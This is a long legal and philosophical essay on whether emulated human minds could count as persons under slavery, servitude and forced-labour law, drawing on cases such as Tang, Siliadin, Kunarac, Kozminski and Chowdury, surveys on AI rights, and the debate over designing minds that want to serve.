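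The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision in 1929. Lord Sankey wrote that the constitution was "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". He also reasoned that its drafters had written "male" elsewhere when they meant only men, so "persons" in the Senate provision must have a wider meaning. He said that anyone who wanted to exclude women from the word should explain why.

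Emulated persons most need a court to reason as Sankey did, by putting the burden on those who want to exclude someone. The Colorado justices who turned away the elephants reasoned instead like the Canadian judges who ruled against Murphy in 1928. The drafters of the slavery bans could also have written "human being", as the drafters of the American Convention on Human Rights did, but most did not. Still, a court has to think a claimant belongs to the general class before it will ask for a reason to exclude her, and even the judges who ruled against Murphy agreed that she was a person. Sankey also described the constitution as a tree that grows "within its natural limits", and he did not need to decide where those limits were.

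### Who did the work

Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, finds encouragement in the American part of this history. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest argues that American law has never had a single definition of "person", that those in power have widened and narrowed the term to suit themselves, and that arguments over sentient AI may come to look like a continuation of earlier arguments over who counts as a person. Forrest would give a system the benefit of the doubt when nobody can tell whether it is sentient.

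These cases can also be read the opposite way. Everyone who gained protection from slavery in them was a human being, and their opponents in court did not rest their case on denying it. The government argued that Standing Bear was not a citizen, and Sah Quah's owner argued that the court had no jurisdiction. The judges removed an exclusion that had been read into a general word, which is a smaller step than extending the word to a new kind of being. Companies are an exception because they are legal persons without being human, and Forrest observes that they have kept their status with less trouble than women, Black Americans or Indigenous people. The Supreme Court has given them protection against searches, freedom of political speech and, in 2014, religious freedom, but people can still own them.

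Judges also did less of the work than the famous cases suggest.

| People left out | What judges did | What legislatures did |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people in England | Stopped masters from removing them by force (1772) | Abolished slavery in most of the empire (1833) |
| Black Americans | Denied them citizenship (1857) | Passed three constitutional amendments after a civil war (1865–70) |
| Debt labourers in the United States | Struck down Alabama's law on wage advances (1911) | Banned peonage (1867) |
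| Native Americans | Let Standing Bear seek habeas corpus (1879) and freed Sah Quah (1886) | Extended citizenship to all of them (1924) |
| Workers in French Africa | No leading ruling | Banned forced labour (1946) |
| Canadian women | Opened the Senate to them (1929) | Gave most of them the federal vote (1918) |

The table makes it look as if protection always grows, because it lists only groups that were eventually included. Elephants and chimpanzees are still excluded. Protection can also shrink, as it did for free Black Americans in 1857, and the recent statutes denying personhood to AI may prove to be another example.

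The drafters of these laws failed to imagine, or did not care about, most of the people the laws came to protect. The fact that nobody in 1865 or 1926 imagined an emulation is therefore a weak reason for refusing to protect one. But none of the cases raised the question of whether a person has to be a human organism. A judge who thinks a person does have to be one can accept every decision in the table and still refuse to protect emulations.

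The record is less ambiguous about who would decide. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to hesitate over AI unless legislation supports them or the systems have first won acceptance by exercising rights and filling social roles over a long period. Standing Bear could farm, earn a living and speak for himself in a courtroom before the law recognised him as a person. Copies on a private server could do none of this in public. A judge might well free one copy on a narrow ground, as Mansfield freed Somerset, and leave the other 999 to the legislature.

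### What people think now

Legislatures mostly follow their voters, and surveys suggest that most American voters do not support legal rights for AI. In a survey published in 2021, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 US adults about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel pleasure or pain, and eight other groups, including animals, companies and people not yet born. Only about a third would grant sentient AI legal personhood or the right to sue in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any of the nine groups. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 national survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning it. A ban on making new minds would not settle how to treat those that already existed.

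These questions were about AI, so they may understate support for emulations of real people. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about brain simulations, though not about their rights. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median estimate of the chance that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But respondents thought machine learning was more likely to produce the first digital mind, with a median estimate of 50%, compared with 15% for brain simulation.

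Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast public opinion ten years later. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe such minds existed, 50% would want to protect them from harm, and 30% would also want to give them civil rights. About 50 people answered these questions, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously.

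The gap between the last two figures matters more here than their exact size. Respondents expected self-ownership, the survey's example of a civil right, to be much less popular than protection from harm. A public with those views might forbid the firm to torment its accountants but still let it own them, as many slave codes did. Some respondents thought that people who had become closely attached to digital minds would campaign for those minds' rights. The accountant's family might do that for her copies if the firm did not keep the copies secret from them.

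## Whether control over a running emulation counts as ownership

Even if a court accepts that copy 412 is a person, the firm can still deny that it keeps slaves. Its lawyers would say that it has never captured or bought anybody, and that it holds a file, rents computers and runs a program, as it would with any other software. Whether this defence works depends on the definition of slavery in the 1926 convention. The 1956 convention and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) repeat that definition in substance, so the answer matters under all three treaties.

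### The wording of the definition

The convention defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The High Court of Australia examined these phrases in *The Queen v Tang* (2008), the prosecution of a brothel owner under a criminal statute that borrows the definition.

Chief Justice Murray Gleeson began with the phrase "status or condition". A status is a legal position, such as being married. By 1926, many of the countries that joined the convention, including Australia, did not recognise slavery as a legal status. Gleeson reasoned that the drafters added "condition" to cover people held as slaves without any support from the law.

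The next phrase refers to the *powers* that go with ownership. Someone can exercise these without having the right itself, as a thief does when driving a stolen car. Gleeson took examples from a 1953 memorandum by the UN Secretary-General, which listed the capacity to make a person an object of purchase, the capacity to use their labour almost without restriction, and an entitlement to what they produce without paying what the work is worth. The firm has all three powers over the accountant's copies.

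The words "any or all" mean that a single power can be enough. Read literally, they cover far too much, since employers profit from their employees' work and parents decide where their small children live. Gleeson therefore required control of the kind and degree that an owner would have if the law allowed people to own people. Harsh and exploitative working conditions alone do not amount to slavery.

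### Legal title or control in fact

Courts have disagreed about whether a slaveholder needs something like legal title to the person. The leading case for requiring it is *Case of Siliadin v. France* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights recounted how Siwa-Akofa Siliadin came to Paris from Togo in January 1994, aged 15. The woman who brought her had promised to send her to school and arrange her immigration papers, but Siliadin's passport was confiscated and she became an unpaid housemaid. The woman then "lent" her to a couple, who decided to keep her. She worked from 7.30 a.m. until about 10.30 p.m., seven days a week, and slept on a mattress on the floor of the baby's room. She escaped once but went back because an uncle told her to. Police raided the couple's home in 1998, after a neighbour alerted an anti-slavery group.

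The European Court of Human Rights held that the couple had subjected Siliadin to forced labour and servitude, but not to slavery. It read the 1926 definition as describing slavery in its "classic" sense, and found no evidence that the couple had "exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her". For servitude, it was enough that a person was obliged through coercion to work for others, had to live on their property and could not change her own condition. Siliadin had no papers, no money and nowhere else to live, and without schooling she could not hope for anything better.

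By that reasoning, there could be almost no slavery left in Europe, because no European state lets one person own another. Gleeson pointed out that the European judges had not discussed the word "condition", the difference between powers and rights, or the words "any or all". He thought it self-evident that the couple had no legal title to Siliadin, but said this would not have been a complete answer if slavery had been seriously at issue.

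On the strict reading, copy 412 could pass the test that Siliadin failed, if it is a person. Her claim of slavery failed because nobody could hold title to her. The firm does hold title to its file, and present law would enforce it. If the firm gave up its title and described itself as a provider of computing services, the copy could still claim to be in servitude, since it must work, has to live on somebody else's machines and cannot change its condition. Article 4 of the European Convention bans servitude as well as slavery.

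The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had already taken a broader view. In 2001 its trial judges convicted Dragoljub Kunarac and Radomir Kovac of enslaving women and girls whom they had held captive during the Bosnian war. They looked for signs of ownership in how the men had behaved:

- control of the victim's movements and physical environment
- psychological control, and measures to prevent escape
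- force, threats or cruel treatment
- how long the control lasted, and whether the captor claimed the victim exclusively
- control of sexuality, and forced labour.

In *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2002), the tribunal's Appeals Chamber approved the list and held that modern forms of slavery differ only in degree from chattel slavery, in which the law treats people as goods. All involve "some destruction of the juridical personality", that is, of the victim's standing as someone with rights.

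Several of these signs would be stronger in a data centre than they were in Bosnia. The firm supplies everything copy 412 sees and hears, and the copy cannot leave unless somebody moves it. Duration is harder to apply, because a copy that the firm resets every evening remembers only one working day. But the ICTY held that slavery has no minimum length and that duration is only one of the factors that determine the quality of the relationship between captor and victim, so a copy that ran for only nine hours could still be a slave.

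The defendant in *Tang* had treated her workers less brutally. Wei Tang owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne, where five women from Thailand had agreed to work. A syndicate in which she had a share paid $20,000 for each of four of the women. Each woman then owed a "debt" of up to $45,000, which she worked off at $50 a customer, six days a week, seeing up to 900 customers in four to six months. Tang kept their passports. Nobody locked the women in, and they had adequate food, lodging and medical care. Two of them cleared their debts, then got their passports back and chose their own hours.

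A jury found Tang guilty of possessing and using slaves. A lower court quashed the convictions, but the High Court restored them. Justice Kenneth Hayne proposed that courts compare what the accused did with the powers an owner would have if the law recognised a right to own another person. The defining feature of those powers is that an owner can exercise them without the other person's assent.

Lawyers in the case had argued over whether Tang bought the women or only contracts for their services. Hayne rejected the distinction because it depended on legal rights, and nobody in Australia can acquire a legal right to a person. He instead judged what the purchase meant by how Tang treated the women afterwards. The same reasoning would apply if the accountant's firm said that it had bought only a software licence.

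The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also looked at actual control in *Case of the Hacienda Brasil Verde Workers v. Brazil* (2016), which concerned forced labour and debt bondage on a cattle ranch in the state of Pará. According to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, this was the court's first judgment on contemporary slavery. Roman (2020) summarises the court's definition of slavery as the exercise of powers attaching to the right of ownership. The court held Brazil responsible even though no Brazilian law made the workers anybody's property. An emulated person in Brazil would still have to meet the American Convention's narrow definition of "person" first.

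Most of these authorities therefore favour control in fact. The international lawyer Jean Allain (2007) described a drawback of this approach in a lecture at the ICC. The word "slavery" lost legal force as campaigners applied it to more and more wrongs, and a UN working group had discussed apartheid, colonialism and incest under that heading. Allain noted that Kevin Bales, a leading writer on modern slavery, had replaced the legal definition with one that required loss of free will, the taking of labour, and violence or the threat of it. Bales's definition would suit emulations badly, because an owner who can reset a worker may never need to threaten anyone.

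### Matching the powers to technical acts

In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of 20 scholars and campaigners including Allain and Bales, adopted *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. The guidelines do not bind any court, but they are the most detailed attempt to define the powers of ownership over a person.

The guidelines treat possession as the foundation of slavery. Possessing a person means controlling them as one might control a thing, in a way that takes away much of their liberty for a period whose end they cannot foresee. Selling or using somebody is evidence of slavery only if it shows control "tantamount to possession", and the controller must also intend to exploit the person. The guidelines do not mention software, so the last column of this table is an inference.

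| Power | Examples in the guidelines | What the firm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Possess | Withholding identity documents, restricting movement | Hold the encryption keys and administrator passwords |
| Use | Taking someone's labour for little or no pay | Run the copy on clients' accounts |
| Manage | A brothel owner putting a day manager in charge | Schedule, pause and reset copies |
| Profit | Keeping the proceeds of a harvest, using a person as collateral | Sell the finished accounts, borrow against the file |
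| Transfer | Selling, giving or bequeathing a person | Send the file to a buyer with its keys |
| Destroy | Disposing of a person after exploiting them | Delete the copy |

The acts in the last column can amount to control over a person even though, as the firm's lawyers might object, each is done to a file or a computer. A jailer also controls prisoners mostly through doors and locks. The Research Network tells courts to look at the substance of a relationship and not simply its form. In substance, whoever holds the keys decides where copy 412 runs, whom it can talk to and whether it runs at all.

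The powers to use an emulation and profit from it are the easiest to prove, but they are the weakest evidence of ownership because ordinary employers have them over their staff too. The power to pause a copy is stronger evidence. Staff sent home when business is slack go on living, whereas a paused copy has no life outside work to go back to and is stored by the firm like a tool.

Resetting and editing have no counterpart in ordinary management. The closest match in the guidelines is an attempt to "forge a new identity" for someone by forcing on them a new religion, language, home or marriage, which the guidelines treat as a sign of possession. An owner who deletes the copy's memory of a grievance, or its wish to leave, does something similar without compelling the copy to do anything.

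Copying does not appear in the table because it fits no single power. The guidelines come closest under transfer, where they mention a slave's condition passing from mother to daughter. Each new copy likewise starts out under the firm's control because the earlier ones were. JURIST's *International Criminal Court issues new anti-slavery guidelines*, a report on the ICC prosecutor's slavery policy, lists reproductive control and family separation among the signs of enslavement. Unlike an enslaved mother, who knew that she had a child, copy 412 might never learn that the firm had made another copy from it.

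Deletion goes beyond what many slaveholders could lawfully do. In a description of slavery that Gleeson cited from the report of Somerset's case, the master had power over the slave's person, property and limbs, "life only excepted". Even if deleting a copy destroys nobody while the stored file survives, as the firm might argue, the firm would still decide whether copy 412 continues to exist, which no employer decides about its staff.

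The guidelines count physical demands that severely curtail "the capacity of the human body" as a form of mistreatment, but this item fits emulations poorly. A copy that starts each day fresh may never become exhausted, so a court would have to judge the firm on its other conduct.

### A host, a guardian and a copy with its own keys

Technical power alone cannot be the test of ownership, because a well-meaning host would have it too. Suppose a university agrees to run a freed copy at cost. Its administrators could pause, duplicate or delete the copy whenever they liked, just as the firm could, but they never do so and gain nothing from hosting it.

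The definition requires that somebody *exercise* the powers of ownership. The Kunarac trial judges held that the mere ability to buy or sell a person was not enough, though actual sales could count. The ICTY's Appeals Chamber left that point open because nobody had argued it. In another war crimes case, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research organisation, the judges said that imprisonment alone did not establish ownership. The university does not imprison the copy as long as it will hand over the file when the copy asks to move. If it refused, it would be detaining the copy, and if it then put the copy to work or on show, it would look much more like an owner.

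Someone can exercise a power through fear, though, without ever pressing a button. Balthasar, in Chomanski's example, can kill a child by remote control, but he never needs to if the child knows about the device and obeys him. In the same way, a firm whose copies all work hard for fear of deletion may never have to delete one. It still exercises its power each time it relies on that fear, and a court that counted only deletions would acquit the slaveholders whose threats worked best.

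A commercial host, which rents its machines to the firm, might have received a lesser right over the copies it runs, as Tang did over the fifth woman in *Tang*. That woman belonged to a syndicate in which Tang had no share, and Hayne reasoned that the syndicate had granted Tang a right, derived from its "ownership", to possess and use her. But Tang put the woman to work in her own business and kept $43 of the $110 that each customer paid. A host that charges the ordinary price for computing, and does not look inside its customers' programs, is more like the brothel's landlord than like Tang. If the host knew what it was running, prosecutors would probably find it easier to charge it with helping the firm than with keeping slaves itself.

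A guardian may take a more active part. Suppose a court puts the accountant's sister in charge of a copy that is too confused to manage. She chooses where it runs and who may talk to it, and pauses it during panic attacks. Good intentions alone would not protect her. The ICTY's judges quoted a Nuremberg tribunal's remark that "there is no such thing as benevolent slavery". People can be slaves even if they are comfortable and well fed. Kunarac denied that one of his captives was his personal property and said he had protected her from a drunken soldier, but the ICTY dismissed his appeal against conviction.

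But the same Nuremberg passage also supports the sister's case. It describes people whose captors took away their freedom "without lawful process" and made them work for nothing. A court gave the sister her authority and can revoke it, and she gets no labour from the copy. Her position would become doubtful if she put the copy to work as a bookkeeper to pay for its electricity. The rule for human wards would probably settle this well enough: the copy may work if it wants to, its earnings belong to it, and the guardian may spend them only on its care. A firm that had itself appointed guardian of 1,000 accountants and went on selling their work would meet none of these conditions.

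In the last case, Copy 412 leaves the firm, taking the only file of its current state, keeps the keys and rents space on a server. The treaty does not explicitly require a slaveholder to be someone other than the slave, but the Research Network describes control of one person "by another", and it is hard to see what enslaving oneself would mean. Copy 412 is free, although it depends on its host as a tenant depends on a landlord.

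Copy 412 then uses the file to start 50 copies for its own accountancy business. Each of the 50 remembers holding the keys and planning the business, but only copy 412 still has the keys. If it makes the others work unpaid and keeps them from leaving, it is doing what the firm did. Sharing their memories does not give it title to them. Letting a copy own its file therefore protects only the copy that holds the keys.

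The firm might have kept an older file. That file would give the firm no direct control over copy 412, but the firm could use it to start a new copy and threaten to mistreat the new copy unless copy 412 came back, much as a trafficker threatens a worker's family.

### Ownership and ordinary dependence

Depending on others for survival does not in itself amount to slavery. A patient on a ventilator will die if a nurse turns it off, yet nobody thinks the hospital owns her. Infants and astronauts also depend on others to survive without being slaves. An emulated person would depend on a machine as the patient does, but for its whole life. If that dependence amounted to slavery, no emulation could ever be free.

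Hayne observed that a person may lack choices for reasons unrelated to the accused, such as immigration status. A court judges the accused against that background, but the accused's own conduct must amount to an exercise of ownership. A copy's need for a computer is background of this kind. The firm becomes an owner by how it uses that need, as Siliadin's employers used her fear of the police.

In most cases it should be enough to ask whether the dependent person can leave, with help if necessary. A hospital patient can ask to move to another hospital, and staff who refused and made her work for them would be treating her as a possession. A freed copy can leave if its host must export its file on request and another host will take it.

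When people cannot leave or cannot choose, the test is whether the person in control must act for their benefit and answer to someone independent. Parents have enormous power over a baby, but they may not sell it, and a court can remove it from them. If only one data centre in the world could run emulations, its copies could not go elsewhere, through nobody's fault, and a court would have to apply the same test to the data centre's managers. The accountant's firm fails both tests, because it does not let copies go and answers to no one for how it treats them.

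The Research Network makes a similar distinction by excluding employers who make "legitimate decisions about the management of workers". Existing employment law roughly defines what an employer may decide about a human worker, but nobody has worked out which decisions about a copy's speed, memory or location would be legitimate, so judges would have considerable discretion. A firm that slowed every copy by half to save electricity might be managing its staff or handling its property. The courts would need to decide several cases before anyone could advise the firm with confidence.

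### Whether title proves slavery or disproves it

The firm's best argument is that its valid title to the file shows the copies are not persons and so cannot be enslaved. Slavery requires a person, and no one can own a person, but the law lets the firm own the file and everything that runs from it. The copies would reply that a title to a person is the plainest possible evidence of slavery. Both sides rely on the firm's title, and each assumes its own answer to whether the copies are persons, which is what it needs to prove.

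The firm's argument fails for the same reason it fails under the Thirteenth Amendment, which freed people whom state law classed as property. The convention covers slavery as a legal status, which existed only where the law let people own other people. "Person" in the definition must therefore mean someone who is a person whether or not local law says so.

The copies also cannot prove that they are slaves just by showing that the firm holds title to them, because the firm owns its spreadsheets too, and those are not slaves. They must first show that they are persons, using evidence about their minds, their origins or whatever else the court accepts. The bundle theory of personhood makes this harder, because it may count freedom from ownership as part of being a person. A judge can avoid this problem by noting that the 1926 definition protects people whose legal standing someone has already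 damaged or destroyed, so it cannot require that standing to be intact.

Once the copies have proved that they are persons, the firm's legal title to them counts heavily against it. Hayne had to ask what powers an owner would have if owning people were lawful, but a judge in the copies' case could look those powers up in ordinary property law. The Research Network notes that an owner normally has security of holding, meaning protection against having their property taken, and that modern slaveholders lack it because states generally do not recognise property in people. The firm would have this protection. If a sympathetic engineer carried off copy 412, the police might recover it and return it to the firm. An emulated worker's legal position would therefore be closer to that of a plantation slave in 1850 than Siliadin's or the Melbourne women's was.

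The firm's sincere belief that it owned the copy could still affect whether anyone went to prison. The High Court of Australia held that prosecutors did not have to prove what Tang believed about the source of her powers. The lower court, and Justice Michael Kirby in dissent, would have required proof that she regarded the women as mere property. The firm's managers would readily admit to regarding their software that way. But even the majority required Tang to have acted intentionally, and the trial judge had told the jury that she must have known the facts that made the women slaves. Tang clearly knew her workers were people, but a manager who honestly thought that copy 412 had no mind could argue that she did not know the most important fact. That might save her from a slavery conviction, but it would give a court no reason to leave the copy under the firm's control.

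## Whether a copy made willing to work is still protected

The accountant's copies have so far wanted to leave. The firm could avoid much of its legal trouble by running copies that want to stay. Unlike an employer of humans, it could edit a copy until the copy liked the work, or start many copies and keep the one that objected least. Whether such a copy would still be protected depends on which ban it relies on, because the law treats consent differently for slavery, servitude and forced labour.

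### How the bans treat consent

Consent matters least for slavery. Tang's workers had agreed to work in her brothel, and the ICTY held in *Kunarac* that prosecutors need not prove a lack of consent. Servitude requires coercion, so a worker who stays by choice is usually not in servitude. The definition of forced labour depends partly on whether the worker is willing.

Under the ILO's 1930 convention, work is forced labour only if somebody exacts it "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker has not "offered himself voluntarily". The committee of experts that supervises the ILO's conventions reads both phrases in the worker's favour. A penalty can be the loss of a right or privilege as well as a beating or a prison sentence. An offer is voluntary only if the worker made it freely, and the worker must still be able to leave after reasonable notice.

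The two tests usually lead to the same result for human workers, because nobody needs to threaten a person who is happy to do the job. An owner who can edit minds could make the tests lead to different results by producing a worker who never made a free choice and never needed threatening.

*Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017) shows why a worker's initial consent does not settle whether the work is forced labour. Forty-two men from Bangladesh had agreed to pick strawberries near the Greek town of Manolada for €22 a day. Their employers made them work 12-hour days under armed guards and told them they would be paid only if they kept working. When a crowd of workers demanded their pay in April 2013, a guard shot and injured about 30 of them.

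The European Court of Human Rights held that this was forced labour. It reasoned that workers do not offer themselves voluntarily if the employer abuses its power or takes advantage of their vulnerability, and that their earlier consent does not rule out forced labour. The court did not call it servitude, because the work was seasonal and the men did not think their situation was permanent.

A copy that agrees to work from the start is far more vulnerable than the strawberry pickers were, since it cannot exist without a host. But the pickers complained about their treatment, so the ruling is less help to a worker who is content throughout.

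### Pressure and contracts in American law

American courts focus on what the employer did. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities, Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, who worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day. The Kozminski family paid them $15 a week at first and later nothing. The family fed and housed them badly, told them not to leave, discouraged their relatives from contacting them, and once threatened to have Molitoris put in an institution. Prosecutors argued that the Kozminskis had "brainwash[ed]" the men into serving them.

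The U.S. Supreme Court held that the crime of involuntary servitude requires the use or threat of physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a rule covering psychological pressure could criminalize parents who got a grown child to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw their affection. She also objected that guilt would depend entirely on the victim's state of mind, so people would not have fair notice of what the law forbade. The Court ordered a new trial because the evidence could support a finding of physical or legal coercion. It did not decide how far the Thirteenth Amendment itself reaches, so a copy that sued directly under the amendment could argue for a broader definition.

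In reply, Congress created a broader offence of forced labour, section 1589 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2024). It covers obtaining work through force, serious harm or abuse of the legal process, through threats of these, or through a scheme to make the worker expect serious harm. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, but it must be serious enough to make a reasonable person with the worker's background, in the same circumstances, keep working to avoid it. The threat can also be against someone else. The labour law blog OnLabor reports that a growing number of workers bring civil suits under this legislation, so a copy might be able to sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

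*Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) deals with workers who agree to stay and then change their minds. Lonzo Bailey, a Black farm labourer, took a $15 advance on a year's work and left after about a month. Alabama law presumed fraud in such cases, and the state's rules of evidence barred him from testifying about his unspoken intentions. The Supreme Court reasoned that a state may not use criminal punishment to make people work off a debt, even if they agreed to the work. The employer could still sue Bailey for the money.

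### Four copies of the accountant

Suppose the firm runs four copies, pays none of them, and obtains their work in different ways.

- **Copy A** wants to stop, but works because the firm has threatened to delete it.
- **Copy B** wanted to stop until the firm edited it. It now enjoys the work and asks for more.
- **Copy C** is unedited. The firm started 1,000 trial copies, gave each a slightly different first day, kept the one that agreed most readily, and deleted the rest.
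- **Copy D** is also unedited. Before the scan, the original signed a contract promising ten years of unpaid work from every copy, and the firm relies on it to keep D working.

If a court accepts that all four are persons, the likely results are as follows.

| | Slavery (1926 definition) | Involuntary servitude (*Kozminski*) | Forced labour (section 1589) | ILO: menace of a penalty | ILO: no voluntary offer |
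|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, threatened | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B**, edited | Yes | Only if editing is physical injury or restraint | Only if editing is force | None after the edit | Probably |
| **C**, selected | Yes | Only if it fears deletion | Only if it fears deletion | Only if it fears deletion | Arguable |
| **D**, under contract | Yes | If the firm threatens force or legal compulsion | If the firm threatens serious harm or misuses the law | If the firm threatens any penalty | Yes, once it asks to stop |

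All four are probably slaves, because the firm controls them as an owner would, regardless of what they want. If the firm let a willing copy take its file and leave whenever it liked, the claim that the copy is a slave would be much weaker.

Copy A's only real difficulty is the word "physical" in *Kozminski*. The firm would say that a program has no body to injure, and that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors could reply that the Court used the word loosely. In explaining an older statute, O'Connor discussed the padrones, men who brought Italian children to American cities to beg and play music. She counted the children as physically coerced because they were stranded and had no means of escape. Justice William Brennan, who disagreed with her definition, called this use of "physical" strained, but a copy stranded on the firm's computers could rely on it.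 Under section 1589 the point hardly matters, because a threat of deletion is a threat of serious harm, whether or not that harm is physical.

Copy D remembers signing the contract and may feel bound by it, even though its lawyers would say that it isn't. As long as D keeps the promise willingly, nobody is forcing it to work. After *Bailey*, the firm could at most sue for damages if D asked to stop, and only if a court first held D to the original's promise. If the firm told D that the courts would order it back to work, the firm would be threatening legal coercion, even though no court would make such an order. O'Connor noted that a threat too implausible to frighten most adults might still coerce somebody more vulnerable. A copy that has never spoken to anyone outside the firm might well believe the firm's threat.

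### Whether editing is itself coercion

Copy B is harder to protect because it is not working to avoid anything. Section 1589 defines serious harm as harm that would make a reasonable person work *in order to avoid it*, so an edit that has already happened fits the definition badly, however much damage it did. The ILO's first test is also hard to meet because B faces no penalty.

If the firm had told B to agree or be edited, the warning would have been a menace. On a literal reading, a firm that warns its workers before editing them therefore risks committing forced labour, and it can remove that risk by giving no warning. A judge would have good reason to avoid this result by treating the edit itself as the coercive act.

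Prosecutors could call the edit "force" under section 1589, which does not define the word. They could also call it physical injury under *Kozminski*. If a surgeon operated on the living accountant's brain without her consent, and she woke up eager to work for the surgeon, nobody would call that psychological pressure. Her being happier afterwards would be no defence. An edit makes the same sort of change to a mind's machinery, without persuading it of anything.

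O'Connor's objections to a broader rule do not apply to editing either. A ban on using software to rewrite people's desires would not cover the ordinary influence of parents or charismatic preachers. It also would not make guilt depend on the victim's state of mind, because the firm would know which file it had changed and when.

Brennan would have covered any method that reduced a worker to a condition like that of slaves before the Civil War, and he gave hypnosis and drug addiction as examples of what could overcome a worker's will. The firm would quote his description of these methods as *nonphysical*. But he said he could not tell which of his examples the majority would consider physical, so the Court's opinion leaves the question open.

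The ILO's second test is easier for B to meet. To offer oneself voluntarily, one must presumably be able not to, and a copy that cannot wish to refuse lacks that ability. The firm might answer that people have many desires they could not give up if they tried. A mother who could not stop wanting to look after her baby still does so voluntarily. B's case differs because the firm gave B the desire to work, against B's wishes at the time, in order to get that work, so the "offer" came from the firm.

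If the firm still had the file from before the edit, a court could check what the emulated worker would otherwise have said. An expert could start an unedited copy and ask whether it wanted the job. No court can do that with a human worker who may have given in to pressure. But the test would create another person to give evidence, and someone would have to look after that person after the trial.

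A copy's consent could still be meaningful after some edits. A copy that found spreadsheets dull might ask for an edit to relieve the boredom, much as a person might take medication to concentrate. Its agreement would carry some weight if it could refuse the edit and could still resign afterwards. That agreement would mean less the more an edit reduced the copy's ability to object.

A thorough edit could also threaten B's standing in court. Under the capacity test proposed on LessWrong, a claimant must be able to make a voluntary choice about its labour. The firm could argue that B can no longer do so and therefore has no right to freedom. A court should reject this argument, as it would if the surgeon made it, because injuring people does not turn them into property.

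### Keeping the copy that says yes

Nobody has tampered with copy C. The firm would say that it interviewed many candidates and hired the keenest, as other employers do. Its candidates were 1,000 versions of one woman, and C's agreement to work is as much her own decision as any other version's refusal.

The comparison with hiring fails because the firm deleted the 999 trial copies it rejected, whereas rejected job candidates normally go home. If those copies were persons, and deletion kills a copy, the firm killed 999 persons. But the killings were not automatically a menace to C, the survivor, because a threat works by making somebody afraid, and C may not know that the others existed.

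C's case therefore depends largely on what it knows. If the firm shows C a record of the deletions before asking it to start work, the menace is plain, and section 1589 fits well because it refers to a scheme meant to make the worker expect serious harm. The firm need not be so direct. If someone told the accountant before her scan that only cooperative copies would survive, every trial copy would wake up remembering it, and C might have agreed most readily because it was the most frightened.

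If C knows nothing about the trials, the forced labour bans give it little to rely on. A lawyer could cite *Chowdury* and argue that the firm took advantage of a worker with nowhere else to exist, but C may be perfectly satisfied. The trials are more useful as evidence of slavery, because someone who creates 1,000 people and destroys all but the most useful exercises an owner's powers over all of them, including the survivor.

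If C tires of the work after a month, and the firm reloads C's first-day file each time, each run looks voluntary on its own. But a judge who saw a full year's records would find a worker that had asked to leave twelve times.

Two economists argued in 2016 about whether owners would behave like this. In his book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations, or "ems", most of them copies of a few hundred highly productive people. Bryan Caplan predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". Hanson replied that Caplan's claims were incredible and reviewed the research on slavery.

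Caplan reasoned that humans would at first choose which brains to copy, and could select docile ones. He thought the main selfish reason not to enslave workers was that an owner cannot tell how much they can do. Copying would remove that obstacle, because the owner could start a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives", see what they achieved, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did less.

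Peter McCluskey, a reader, objected that this would work only for uniform tasks that hardly changed. An owner who checked fast emulations once a day would leave them unsupervised for what felt to them like years. Another reader, Matt Cederholm, asked why owners would not just copy people who already enjoyed serving others.

Caplan's forecast mostly describes copy A. A worker under threat of pain is doing forced labour on any definition, so choosing docile workers would not protect an owner who also threatened them. The forced labour bans would probably not cover the worker Cederholm suggests, because nobody would have edited it, deleted its rivals or threatened it. The slavery ban would still apply if the owner controlled the worker as property. Caplan was untroubled by his forecast because he thinks emulations would not be conscious or feel pain. If he is right, none of the four copies has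 the mind that the term "emulated person" assumes.

### The dispute over willing servants

Philosophers disagree about whether it is acceptable to make a mind that wants to serve. Steve Petersen defends doing so in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He accepts that intelligent robots could be people and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he takes slavery to mean forcing people to work against their will, and a robot designed from scratch to love doing laundry would not be working against its will. He compares it to a retriever, which people have bred to enjoy fetching.

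The usual reply is that the same argument would allow people to engineer humans who love menial work, like the Delta caste in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Petersen also feels that this is wrong, but finds it surprisingly hard to say why. The best explanation may be that such servants would lead less fulfilling lives. But the servant designed to love laundry could not have had a better life as a sculptor, because if its makers had designed a sculptor, somebody else would have existed. It is hard to say whom an act wrongs if that individual would otherwise never have existed, a difficulty philosophers call the nonidentity problem.

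Petersen developed the argument in *Designing People to Serve*, which imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that can build any kind of person. He finds no convincing reason not to build a person who loves doing laundry, though he admits he sometimes still feels that something is "ethically fishy".

Petersen limits his argument to minds that begin with their servile desires, so it does not justify what the firm did to copy B. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person such desires against their will, and he says that forcing a robot to continue after it had changed its mind would be slavery.

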